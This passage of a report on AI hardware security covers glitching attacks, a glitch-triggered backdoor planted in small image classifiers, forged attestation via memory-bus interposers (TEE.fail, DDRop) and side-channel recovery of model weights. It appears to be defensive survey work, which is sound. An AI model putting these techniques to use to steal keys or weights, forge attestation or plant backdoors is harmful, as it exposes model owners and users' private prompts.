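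A separate security chip keeps the key away from the main processor, but adds a connection that an attacker can tap unless the maker encrypts it. The chip itself can also have weaknesses. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux used laser faults to attack a security chip that is widely used for secure boot in connected devices.

The best place for a key is usually a key slot, a store inside the chip's encryption circuit where software can use the key without reading it. Tesla's Autopilot computer downloads encrypted weights, and the decrypted weights never leave protected memory in the neural processing unit. But the key that decrypts the weights is stored in readable form in the safety processor's memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the keys an attacker can extract. The chip's root keys seem to be safe, and the researchers recommend using key slots wherever possible.

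### Glitching past the locks

Kühnapfel and colleagues got in by voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply. Each signal in a digital circuit has to settle before the next clock tick, and signals slow down when the voltage drops, so a very short dip can make the chip store a wrong value or skip an instruction. If this happens while the boot ROM is comparing two hashes, the chip may treat a mismatch as a match. Electromagnetic glitching can work without electrical contact. The attacker holds a small coil close to the chip and sends a pulse through it, which induces stray currents in the chip's wiring. With either method, a weak disturbance does nothing and a strong one usually crashes the chip, so attackers make many attempts.

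On the Tesla computer, the team replaced the root certificate with its own and glitched the comparison. This worked in 292 of 60,083 attempts, which at 33 attempts per second is about one success every six seconds. The team measured this rate on only one chip and had to remove components from the board first. Much the same attack had worked on the previous generation of the computer, and Tesla had added no new protection against it.

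Glitching can defeat even the fuses meant to make a lock permanent. In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate described such an attack on Nvidia's GA100, the chip in both the A100 and the cheap mining card mentioned earlier. Nvidia had used fuses and firmware to disable much of the mining card's memory and processing power. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* explains that Kate disturbed the supply voltage until the fuse controller accepted writes it normally rejects. She could then blow more fuses, which turned the disabled parts back on. She thinks a secure design would let extra blown fuses only restrict a chip further, because a blown fuse can't be restored.

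Nine of Kate's ten cards had all 80 GB of memory working, and the tenth had 64 GB. TechRadar reports that in one test of 16-bit arithmetic, an unlocked card managed 85.9 trillion operations per second, compared with 72.5 trillion for a normal A100. Nvidia enables only 108 of the chip's 128 processing units on an A100, while Kate's cards had at least 120 working. But the test did not use the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. TechRadar also says that error correction is untested and the fast link between GPUs does not fully work, while Tom's Hardware says her best card has the full feature set. TechRadar's account is more specific and probably safer to rely on. Kate told Nvidia before publishing, but the company can do little about chips it has already sold.

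The writable fuses matter more for security than the speed does, because makers also use fuses to close debug ports and store keys. Neither account reports that Kate extracted a key or a model, and her result does not show that newer Nvidia chips have the same flaw.

### Wrong answers from a disturbed classifier

Attackers can also aim a glitch at the model's arithmetic. Most early experiments gave researchers little control over the errors they produced. In one experiment cited by Hommes and colleagues, Fukuda and colleagues cut short a loop in the network's final step, and the network then put every input in the same class.

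Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested a commercial USB accelerator with three image classifiers. In each of 1,536 trials, they fired one electromagnetic pulse at a sensitive spot. Depending on the model and the timing, 18% to 31% of pulses reduced accuracy from above 70% to below 5%. In these cases, the stick still returned results as normal, but it kept giving wrong answers until the researchers reloaded the model. Another 12% to 40% of pulses made the device fail outright.

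Pulses caused faults even when the stick was idle with a model loaded, so a check at loading time cannot catch all such faults. The lasting effect also makes the attack more useful than covering a camera's lens, because the camera may go on misclassifying things long after the attacker has left. The team tested only one stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison.

How a model stores its weights affects how much damage a pulse does. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, fired pulses at a memory chip holding the weights of four image classifiers. With floating-point weights, a single fault destroyed accuracy almost completely, because it could turn a weight into an invalid number that spoiled later calculations. Integers have a limited range, so a corrupted one does less harm. The largest network, VGG-11, kept an accuracy of around 70% with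 8-bit integers. Quantising weights to integers therefore gives small devices some protection against random faults, though not against carefully selected bit flips.

To force a specific wrong answer, Hommes and colleagues planted a backdoor in small image classifiers. The classifiers worked normally until one intermediate value inside the network reached a particular extreme. A glitch during inference could produce that value, so the input image needed no suspicious pattern. When the value was present, the backdoor forced the chosen answer in 99.2% to 100% of cases on handwritten digits and 95.3% to 100% on small colour photographs. These rates exclude glitches that fail to produce the value. The attacker must tamper with the model before delivery and get close to the device later, which makes this attack much harder than causing random errors.

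The classifiers in that experiment were small, but commercial products are vulnerable too. ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), a conference abstract that gives no success rates, reports that faults made a commercial neural processing unit detect nonexistent objects and miss real ones, with high confidence and no interruption in service.

### What protects against glitches

Chip makers can have the boot ROM repeat important checks and add random delays, so an attacker has to hit several hard-to-predict moments. They can also build in sensors that reset the chip when the supply voltage dips. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Abdellatif and Hériveaux used two laser faults against the security chip they tested, and a supply-voltage sensor may miss a laser pulse. A company that buys finished chips cannot change the boot ROM, so it should ask about glitch resistance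 before choosing a processor.

Device makers have more control over what happens during inference. Kučerák and colleagues recommend a watchdog, a timer that restarts the accelerator when it stops responding. To catch lasting corruption, the device can regularly classify a few stored test images and reload the model if the answers change. Comparing the raw scores as well as the final answers makes this check more sensitive. The check still misses faults that don't affect the test images, and the device may give wrong answers until the next check.

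Small or momentary errors are harder to catch. Running the same model on two accelerators can reveal a disagreement, and a third allows a majority vote, but this multiplies the hardware cost, which may be worthwhile in a vehicle but is hard to justify in a doorbell. Redundancy also won't help if all the accelerators load the same tampered model, so the device has to check the model file's signature first.

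## What attestation and memory encryption prove when someone holds the machine

A company that rents a server, or runs cameras in other people's buildings, can't open the machine to check it. Secure boot may stop the machine from starting unsigned software, but it gives the company no evidence that it has done so. Attestation is supposed to provide that evidence. The hardware signs a statement about which chip it is and which software it is running, and the company checks the signature before sending any data or the key to an encrypted model.

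### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

The manufacturer first gives each chip its own secret. In Nvidia's GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), this is a key fused into the hardware, with a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. Further certificates link the chip's certificate to Nvidia's root certificate, so a customer who trusts that root can check whether any of these GPUs is genuine.

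The machine then measures its software, which means computing a hash of the code as it loads. Even a tiny change to the code gives a different hash. An Nvidia GPU mixes its firmware measurements with the fused secret to derive its signing key, so altered firmware should produce a different key.

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide describes the next steps for TDX, Intel's technology for protecting a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a server with others). The virtual machine requests a report of its own measurements from the processor. A small protected program confirms that the report comes from the same server and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. The signed report is called a quote.

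The customer, or a service the customer trusts, then checks that the quote's signature leads back to Intel, that the processor's security components are recent enough, and that the measurements match the expected software. The quote should also contain a random number the customer has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as new.

A valid attestation quote proves that a key certified by the manufacturer signed a statement about particular software. The statement is only reliable if the key never left its chip and nobody could falsify the measurements before they were signed. A quote also doesn't show whether the software has bugs, where the chip is or who can open the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, calls the missing part custody and says most discussions confuse it with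 attestation.

The lack of location information in attestation matters even for an ordinary encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

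### How the GPU depends on the processor

The software a quote describes normally runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's older SGX protects selected parts of a program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor keeps other software, including the cloud provider's operating system, out of the protected area. It also encrypts the area's data before writing it to memory, so someone who taps the memory connection should see only ciphertext (scrambled data).

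A large language model also needs a GPU, which is outside the processor's protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the system encrypts its PCIe link to the processor and the links between GPUs. The customer checks an Intel quote for the virtual machine and a separate Nvidia report for the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after both checks succeed. From then on, this should protect the weights, prompts and generated text as they move through the machine.

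The GPU's report can't replace the Intel quote. The report shows that a genuine GPU is in the right mode, but the software that sends work to the GPU runs on the main processor. Only the quote shows that this software is in a protected virtual machine. If someone can forge the quote, the customer may be sending prompts to an ordinary program whose memory the operator can read.

### Building a dictionary of encrypted values

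Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the physical address where the data is written. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a model that screens X-rays writes each patient's result to the same memory address, and nothing else in that small block of memory changes. The ciphertexts in this example are invented.

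| Patient | Result written | Ciphertext on the memory connection |
|---|---|---|
| First | Clear | 9C 4E 10 … |
| Second | Clear | 9C 4E 10 … |
| Third | Suspicious | 27 B1 F3 … |
| Fourth | Clear | 9C 4E 10 … |

Without the key, an observer can tell that the third patient's result was different. If the observer also submits an X-ray with a known result, they learn which ciphertext represents that result and can read every later result at that address. By repeating this with other known results, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to results, though they need a new one for each address. This works for data with few possible values but is of little use for a long text, which seldom repeats exactly.

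This method can work against a secret signing key, even though the key is long and random, because the code that makes a signature handles its secret numbers a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, the code looks up an entry in a table, which has only 16 entries if the groups are four bits long. An observer with a dictionary of those entries can see which one the code picked and recover the secret number piece by piece.

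In ECDSA, a common signature method, the number that leaks this way is *k*, a random value used for a single signature. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. Observing one signature can be enough to recover the permanent private key, because anyone who knows *k* can calculate that key as *d = (sk − m)/r*, where *m* comes from the signed message and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number.

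Intel's earlier version of SGX, for ordinary PCs, had a better design because it varied the encryption on every write, so repeated data did not produce repeated ciphertext. According to the poster *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), switching to deterministic encryption on servers helped raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Varying the ciphertext would still leave the memory addresses readable, as Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*.

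### TEE.fail and related attacks

TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used such a dictionary on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. The researchers built an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot, and connected it to an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly by buying second-hand. They needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons to build the board.

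Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the operating system. The researchers used this control to place the target data on the one memory channel they could observe and to pause the protected program at the right moments. TEEs are supposed to withstand a hostile operating system, so this requirement is a smaller obstacle than it sounds.

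On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server that had Intel's highest trust rating at the time, the team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the keys that sign quotes. With it, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX quote for software running without protection. Intel lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. This breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality, but it is less serious than extracting the key behind AMD's own attestation would be.

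For AI, the most important test involved dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. Using forged Intel quotes, the researchers could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model and a hosted programming notebook without TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation. The GPU report was genuine, so the attack did not require Nvidia's key. Even if a customer had checked every attestation, whoever ran the machine could have read their prompts.

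Two attacks from the month before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap used the same dictionary method. Battering RAM was an active attack that manipulated the memory signals so that two addresses pointed to the same location, which let the attacker reach protected data. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that active attacks also work on DDR5.

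| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel key and forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 | Broke protections on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel key and forged SGX and TDX quotes |
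| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards selected writes | $159 | Forged TDX measurements without stealing a key |

DDRop exploits the processor's inability to check whether the data it reads and decrypts from memory is the latest version. If the interposer discards a write, the processor accepts the old data as current. The researchers used this to gain control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine may access. They then replaced the recorded measurement of their own backdoored virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. The processor signed the false measurement with its real key, so better protection for the key would not have prevented the attack.

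Intel recommends a stronger memory mode, which adds cryptographic integrity checks, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode prevents attackers using DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the measurement of their own.

### The argument over physical access

Like Intel, AMD considers physical attacks outside the threat model, the list of attackers a product should withstand. Intel points out that it described the limits of this memory encryption in 2021, including that it does not protect against replayed data. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

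The researchers reply that many customers buy this technology so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. Some blockchain networks, for instance, let anyone join with a server at home if it passes attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that their attack takes one short visit to install the board and then runs entirely in software. They mention technicians, tampering in transit and government orders as possible ways to get that access. In the Ritual essay, strangers at the large cloud providers are a smaller concern, because it would be hard to install equipment on a running server there unnoticed.

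The vendors disclosed the limits in their technical papers, but their marketing makes them easy to miss. In its platform security report, Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. That protection holds against a hostile operating system if the software and firmware are sound, but not against someone with a $159 board and access to the memory slots.

### What changed in 2026

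None of the 2026 changes makes existing servers resistant to interposers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on current processors with an update. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will end SGX after its next server generation and concentrate on TDX, with better attestation and protected links to other devices. Intel did not give security as the reason. AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to the back of its Versal Gen 2 chips (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*). This could help makers of embedded devices, but the interposer attacks target server processors, not Versal chips.

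*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) defines a draft format for a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The customer compares the machine's identifier in that statement with the one in the quote. A forger using a key stolen from a server at home would fail this check, because the key's certificate contains that server's identifier. The forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, by the Intel moderator Benny_Intel, describes the first release of an Intel tool that extracts the identifiers needed for signing. By default, the tool makes these statements valid for five years, which is long for a machine that the owner might sell, and the draft recommends shorter periods.

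Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In tests, it added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of an Intel quote. It assumes that the organisation guards its own machines and buys them from safe sources, so a customer can use it to identify the organisation they are trusting but not to check whether the organisation deserves that trust.

According to the Ritual essay, Microsoft's attestation includes a signature showing that the machine runs in its Azure cloud. Google had no equivalent for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines when the essay appeared, but was reportedly working on one. Every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further admission checks or added them.

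Guards and locks don't stop attacks through software, and researchers demonstrated two against AMD in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes the first, in which malicious motherboard firmware could read protected memory and forge attestation reports with a 100% success rate. AMD has released firmware updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the second, in which researchers extracted the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can presumably sign a report that falsely shows fully updated firmware, so customers with valuable data should probably avoid those processors.

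### When an operator can rely on attestation

Attestation is reasonable evidence if the machine is in a guarded building and the customer trusts its owner not to tamper with it. It can then reveal that an intruder has replaced the software, and the TEE protects against other customers and against administrators who can't enter the server room. The customer should ask for proof of custody and reject outdated firmware. The operator should inspect the memory slots when a server arrives and after repairs, although a modified memory module would be harder to spot than an added board.

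Attestation is weak evidence when the party being checked holds the machine. A company that installs its model on a customer's server can't rely on attestation to keep the weights from that customer. In federated learning, a server might use attestation to assure device owners that it only averages their updates, but the server's operator is the party they need protection from. They would need evidence that someone other than the operator controls the building where the server is kept.

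The published interposers fit servers, not phones or cameras, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of everyday phones and laptops need not worry about DDRop. But someone who holds a device can attack it in other ways, such as the voltage glitching that exposed keys on Tesla's computer. A phone's attestation is useful for detecting malware that its owner doesn't know about, but much less useful for detecting what the owner has done deliberately.

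If strangers must hold the machines, it helps to limit the secrets on each one. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX, gave every participating server the same master key, so when the TEE.fail team broke into one protected area, they could read the whole network's private data. Wrong results are easier to deal with than leaks, because several operators can run the same job and compare answers. But each additional operator is another place where secrets can leak, so the most valuable weights and any key shared across the fleet should stay off these machines.

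## How power draw and radio emission reveal model weights

Encryption in storage and memory does not hide a model's weights while the chip is computing with them. An attacker who records the chip's power draw or radio emission, and knows the model's inputs, can sometimes work out the weights. This has worked well on small models in simple chips, but on GPUs it has recovered only small parts of models.

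### Why power draw depends on data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a tiny piece of wiring. To turn a 0 into a 1, transistors connect the wiring to the power supply and charge flows in. To turn it back, they let the charge drain away. Wiring that keeps its value needs hardly any charge, so a step that changes twenty bits draws a little more current than one that changes two. The changing current gives off a weak radio signal, so that signal also varies with the data.

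Attackers usually predict this difference with one of two counts. The Hamming weight is the number of 1 bits in a value. It suits microcontrollers because these chips reset the wires that carry data to all zeros before each instruction, so each 1 in the next value draws charge (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, *CSI NN*, 2019). The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when a new value overwrites an old one. It suits registers, the small stores inside a processor that hold intermediate results. Replacing 3 (binary 011) with 4 (binary 100) changes three bits, so the Hamming distance is 3, although the Hamming weight of 4 is only 1.

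*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) divides a chip's power draw into a part that depends on the data, a part that depends on the operation, a constant part and noise. A measurement on the supply line captures the sum of these parts for the whole chip. A small probe held close to the chip mostly picks up the nearest circuits, which helps a lot when many circuits are busy at once.

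### Reading the architecture

The part of the signal that depends on the operation can reveal a model's architecture, often with little statistical analysis. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons in a small network by looking at a single trace. Each neuron showed up as a run of multiplications followed by its activation function, the formula a neuron applies to its total. They could also identify the function by how long it took. On an 8-bit microcontroller, ReLU, the simplest, took about 6 microseconds on average, and softmax, the slowest, took more than 800.

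GPUs also run a network one layer after another, so the layers leave a recognisable sequence in the signal. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered detailed architectures with a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable. Like the attack from 6 metres away in the first section, this revealed no weights. But an attacker who knows the architecture knows which calculations to look for, and most attacks on weights assume this knowledge.

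### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

In correlation power analysis, the attacker runs the model on known inputs and records a trace of the chip's power draw for each. For each guess at a weight's value, they calculate what the chip would have computed and predict the power draw from the number of 1 bits in the result. The guess whose predictions best match the measurements is probably right.

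Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 by a secret weight *w*, and an attacker measures power draws of 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 4.1 in arbitrary units. The table gives each product in binary, followed by its number of 1 bits.

| Input | Measured power | If *w* = 3 | If *w* = 1 | If *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 11 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 10 → 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 110 → 2 | 10 → 1 | 100 → 1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1001 → 2 | 11 → 2 | 110 → 2 |
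| 5 | 4.1 | 1111 → 4 | 101 → 2 | 1010 → 2 |

The guess *w* = 3 predicts 2, 2, 2, 4, which rises and falls much as the measurements do. The correlation coefficient measures how closely the two lists match. The attacker subtracts each list's average from its entries, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives 3.15. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squares, √(3.00 × 3.33), gives about 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. For *w* = 1, the same calculation gives about 0.52. The units don't matter, because the coefficient only measures whether the lists rise and fall together.

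The guesses *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 predict the same power for every input, because doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end without changing the number of 1s. For the same reason, the winning guess, 3, can't be distinguished from 6 or 12. Measuring the power drawn by the products alone therefore leaves some weights ambiguous.

Partial sums help to settle this, because a neuron adds each product to a running total that also leaks. If the total is 1 before the chip adds the product, a weight of 3 gives new totals of 4, 7, 10 and 16, which contain 1, 3, 2 and 1 one bits. A weight of 6 gives 7, 13, 19 and 31, which contain 3, 3, 3 and 5, so the two guesses now predict different leakage.

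The first weight has no running total before it, and Brosch and colleagues could not identify it by itself on their test chip, partly because loading the next input drowned out the signal. They recovered the first two weights together by trying all 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit values, and about 20,000 traces were enough. An attacker can then recover later weights one at a time, because each recovered weight gives the running total needed for the next. Once a layer's weights are recovered, its outputs serve as the known inputs to the next layer.

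### Small networks on microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues applied this method to an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3, a type of processor found in wearables and cameras. They opened the chip packages to get a clearer signal and fed in random inputs, assuming no knowledge of the architecture. They used about 1,000 traces to recover a weight on the 8-bit chip, and 10,000 to 50,000 for an image classifier on the Arm chip.

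The largest network they copied recognised handwritten digits and, judging by its layer sizes, had about 280,000 weights. The copy was 98.15% accurate, compared with 98.16% for the original. The recovered weights were approximate. In one test, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. Code-breaking requires exact values, but an error this small makes almost no difference to a neural network.

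Exact recovery is possible with more preparation. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recorded 50,000 traces on a Cortex-M4 with weights they knew, and built a statistical profile of how the chip leaks. They then recovered all 32 bits of an unknown weight in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, and in every attempt with 263 or more. But they recovered only the first weight of a tiny network, which is the easiest weight to attack, and they built the profile on the same board they attacked. A real attacker would have to build it on a different board, where the signal might differ.

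### Why parallel hardware is harder to read

Brosch and colleagues studied how much parallel hardware hinders the attack, using a design in which several units multiply the same input by different weights. In a simulation without measurement noise, the correct guess stopped standing out at about 15 parallel units. On a real FPGA, the attack failed at about eight, even with 100,000 traces.

More traces would not necessarily have helped. Random noise averages out, but the other units were processing the same inputs, so their power draw was partly correlated with the target's. A wrong guess could therefore match the total power draw better than the right one. Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a local probe that picks up only a few units.

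*BarraCUDA*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, showed that GPUs leak weights through their radio emission. The team knew the model's architecture and had an identical device to practise on. They removed the heatsinks from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards and placed a probe near the power supply capacitors. They targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 weights and biases (constants added to a neuron's total) from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces (recordings of the emission) collected over ten days. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 weights from the first layer using up to 3 million traces.

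On the Orin Nano, the team stopped after one layer because the chip multiplies and adds four 8-bit weights in a single instruction. In the deeper layers, an attacker therefore has to guess four weights at once, from about 4.3 billion combinations. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which is hard to do for devices in public places, such as a camera on a lamp post.

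### Modelling a whole group of threads

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to the GPU's specialised Tensor Cores. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally carry out the same instruction together. *BarraCUDA* had modelled the power of one thread and treated the rest as noise, although many of the other threads use the same weight at the same moment, with different inputs that the attacker also knows.

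The new attack therefore predicts the power of the group. In the network the researchers tested, one instruction multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs and wrote 16 results to registers. For each guess, they calculated how many bits would change in each of these registers and added the counts:

*P* = HD(old₁, new₁) + HD(old₂, new₂) + … + HD(old₁₆, new₁₆)

HD is the Hamming distance. If the 16 results varied independently and nothing else drew power, a prediction for one of them would have a correlation of 1/√16, or 0.25, with the total, and a prediction for all 16 would have a correlation of 1. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so in this ideal case an attacker using the group model needs about a sixteenth as many. Real chips have other sources of noise, so the gain is smaller.

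With this model, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. They say *BarraCUDA* needed millions, which slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board. However, the new attack worked against a faster clock and more parallel circuits.

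The researchers also exploited the way an image network applies the same weight to many parts of a picture, one after another. Combining three of these moments from each trace reduced the number of traces needed to recover one example weight to about 10,000. In all of these attacks, the researchers chose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero so that each result depended on a single weight.

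### Detecting a leak from a metre away

A signal can depend on a weight without being clear enough to reveal it. To detect leakage, a researcher changes a weight they control and uses a statistical comparison called TVLA to test whether the recorded signals change. To extract an unknown weight, an attacker has to pick the right value from thousands or billions of candidates. Copying a full model means doing this for nearly every weight in every layer, with errors small enough for the copy to work.

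Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, and recorded the card's radio emissions with an antenna. The signal changed measurably when they changed one weight in the first layer. They could also tell from the signal how many tokens the model had generated.

The researchers then tried to identify weights from 100 cm away, through a pane of glass, using 2 million traces. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and looked for the eighth in each of three matrices. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is far better than chance, so the emissions carry information about the weights at that distance. But an attacker who chose the top-ranked candidate would have been wrong in two of the three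 cases, and would not normally know the seven neighbouring weights. The researchers call exploitation "not yet practical".

Language models also make it harder for an attacker to choose useful inputs. The attacker can choose the words of a prompt, but the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so the attacker can't set selected numbers to zero. On the RTX 4090, each result combined eight weights. Even if the attacker could hold the contribution of the other seven constant, which the fixed lists make difficult, they would still have up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations to try for one weight.

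| Device | Model | What the attacker knew or controlled | Traces | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P and Cortex-M3 microcontrollers (2019) | Small classifiers | Random known inputs, but not the architecture | About 1,000 to 50,000 | Approximate copies of whole networks |
| Cortex-M4 microcontroller (2026) | Tiny test network | Architecture, chosen inputs, practice on the same board | 171 to 263, after 50,000 for practice | One, exactly |
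| Jetson Nano (2025) | EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture, known inputs, an identical device | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and biases in two layers |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ordinary cores (2025) | EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture, chosen inputs where needed, an identical device | Up to 3 million | 316 in the first layer |
| Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores (2026) | Two-layer image network | Architecture, chosen inputs | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | All 288 in the first layer |
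| RTX 4090, 100 cm away through glass (2026) | Llama 3.2 1B | Architecture, inputs, seven neighbouring weights | 2 million | One of three tested |

### Why a fine-tuned model has fewer secrets

Many companies adapt a public model to their own purposes. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they leave the original weights fixed and train two small matrices, *A* and *B*, for each large matrix *W* they want to adjust. The model then uses *W + BA* in place of *W*. An attacker can download *W*, so only *A* and *B* are secret.

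If *W* has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a typical rank of 8, *B* is 2,048 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 2,048, so together they contain 32,768 secret weights, 128 times fewer than *W*. Horvath and colleagues argue that this reduction brings attacks on language models closer to being practical.

LoRA reduces the number of secret weights, but a developer who adapts 30 matrices of this size still has nearly a million, compared with the 288 that the researchers recovered from the Jetson. They targeted Llama's ordinary matrices and did not test the attack on a LoRA model. Some developers add *BA* into *W* before shipping the model, so the chip never processes the small matrices separately. The attacker would then have to measure slight changes to the large matrix and work backwards, which might be possible in principle but would leave less room for error.

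### How far this reaches towards billions of weights

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found in simulation that the attacks do not scale as earlier work had expected. Batina and colleagues had expected the effort to grow in proportion to the size of the network, and the *BarraCUDA* team had expected deeper layers to need no more traces than early ones. The new result is hard to dismiss as a rival group's scepticism, because Batina and two other members of the *BarraCUDA* team co-wrote the paper.

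The simulation gave the attacker noise-free measurements. Without noise, an attacker can recover the key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. Extracting a working copy of an eight-layer image classifier took 5,000 traces, and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, even 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000. The 11-layer network has 9.7 million weights and ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so depth seems to matter more than size. Three networks are a small sample, but the number of traces needed also rose with depth within the 11-layer network, from 500 for the second layer to 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

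Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover partly because a classifier discards information as it works. Those layers receive less varied numbers, many of them zero, and an attacker using correlation needs variety to tell guesses about a weight apart. Random images make this worse, so an attacker does better with realistic ones. *BarraCUDA* used random inputs and random weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that in their own eight-layer network, weights drawn the same way produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on. Success on the first layers of such a model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on the deep layers of a trained one.

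Rounding also makes weights harder to recover. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit format represents only numbers about 0.008 apart. If the running total is 10 and two neighbouring guesses for a weight change it by amounts that differ by 0.0001, the chip will usually store the same total for both. The total tends to grow as a neuron adds more products, so the later weights in a long sum are the hardest to recover. Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the attack did not recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

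Real measurements are noisy, so they require many more traces. Adding a small amount of simulated noise multiplied the number needed by about a hundred. At a noise level matched to *BarraCUDA*'s measurements, the first layer alone required more than 10 million traces.

An attacker can accept some errors, because the rounding that hides a weight often cancels the effect of getting it slightly wrong. A partial copy is also useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took much less training data than starting from scratch. The resulting model was also better for testing images designed to fool the original. A model may therefore still be at risk when an attacker can reach only its first few layers.

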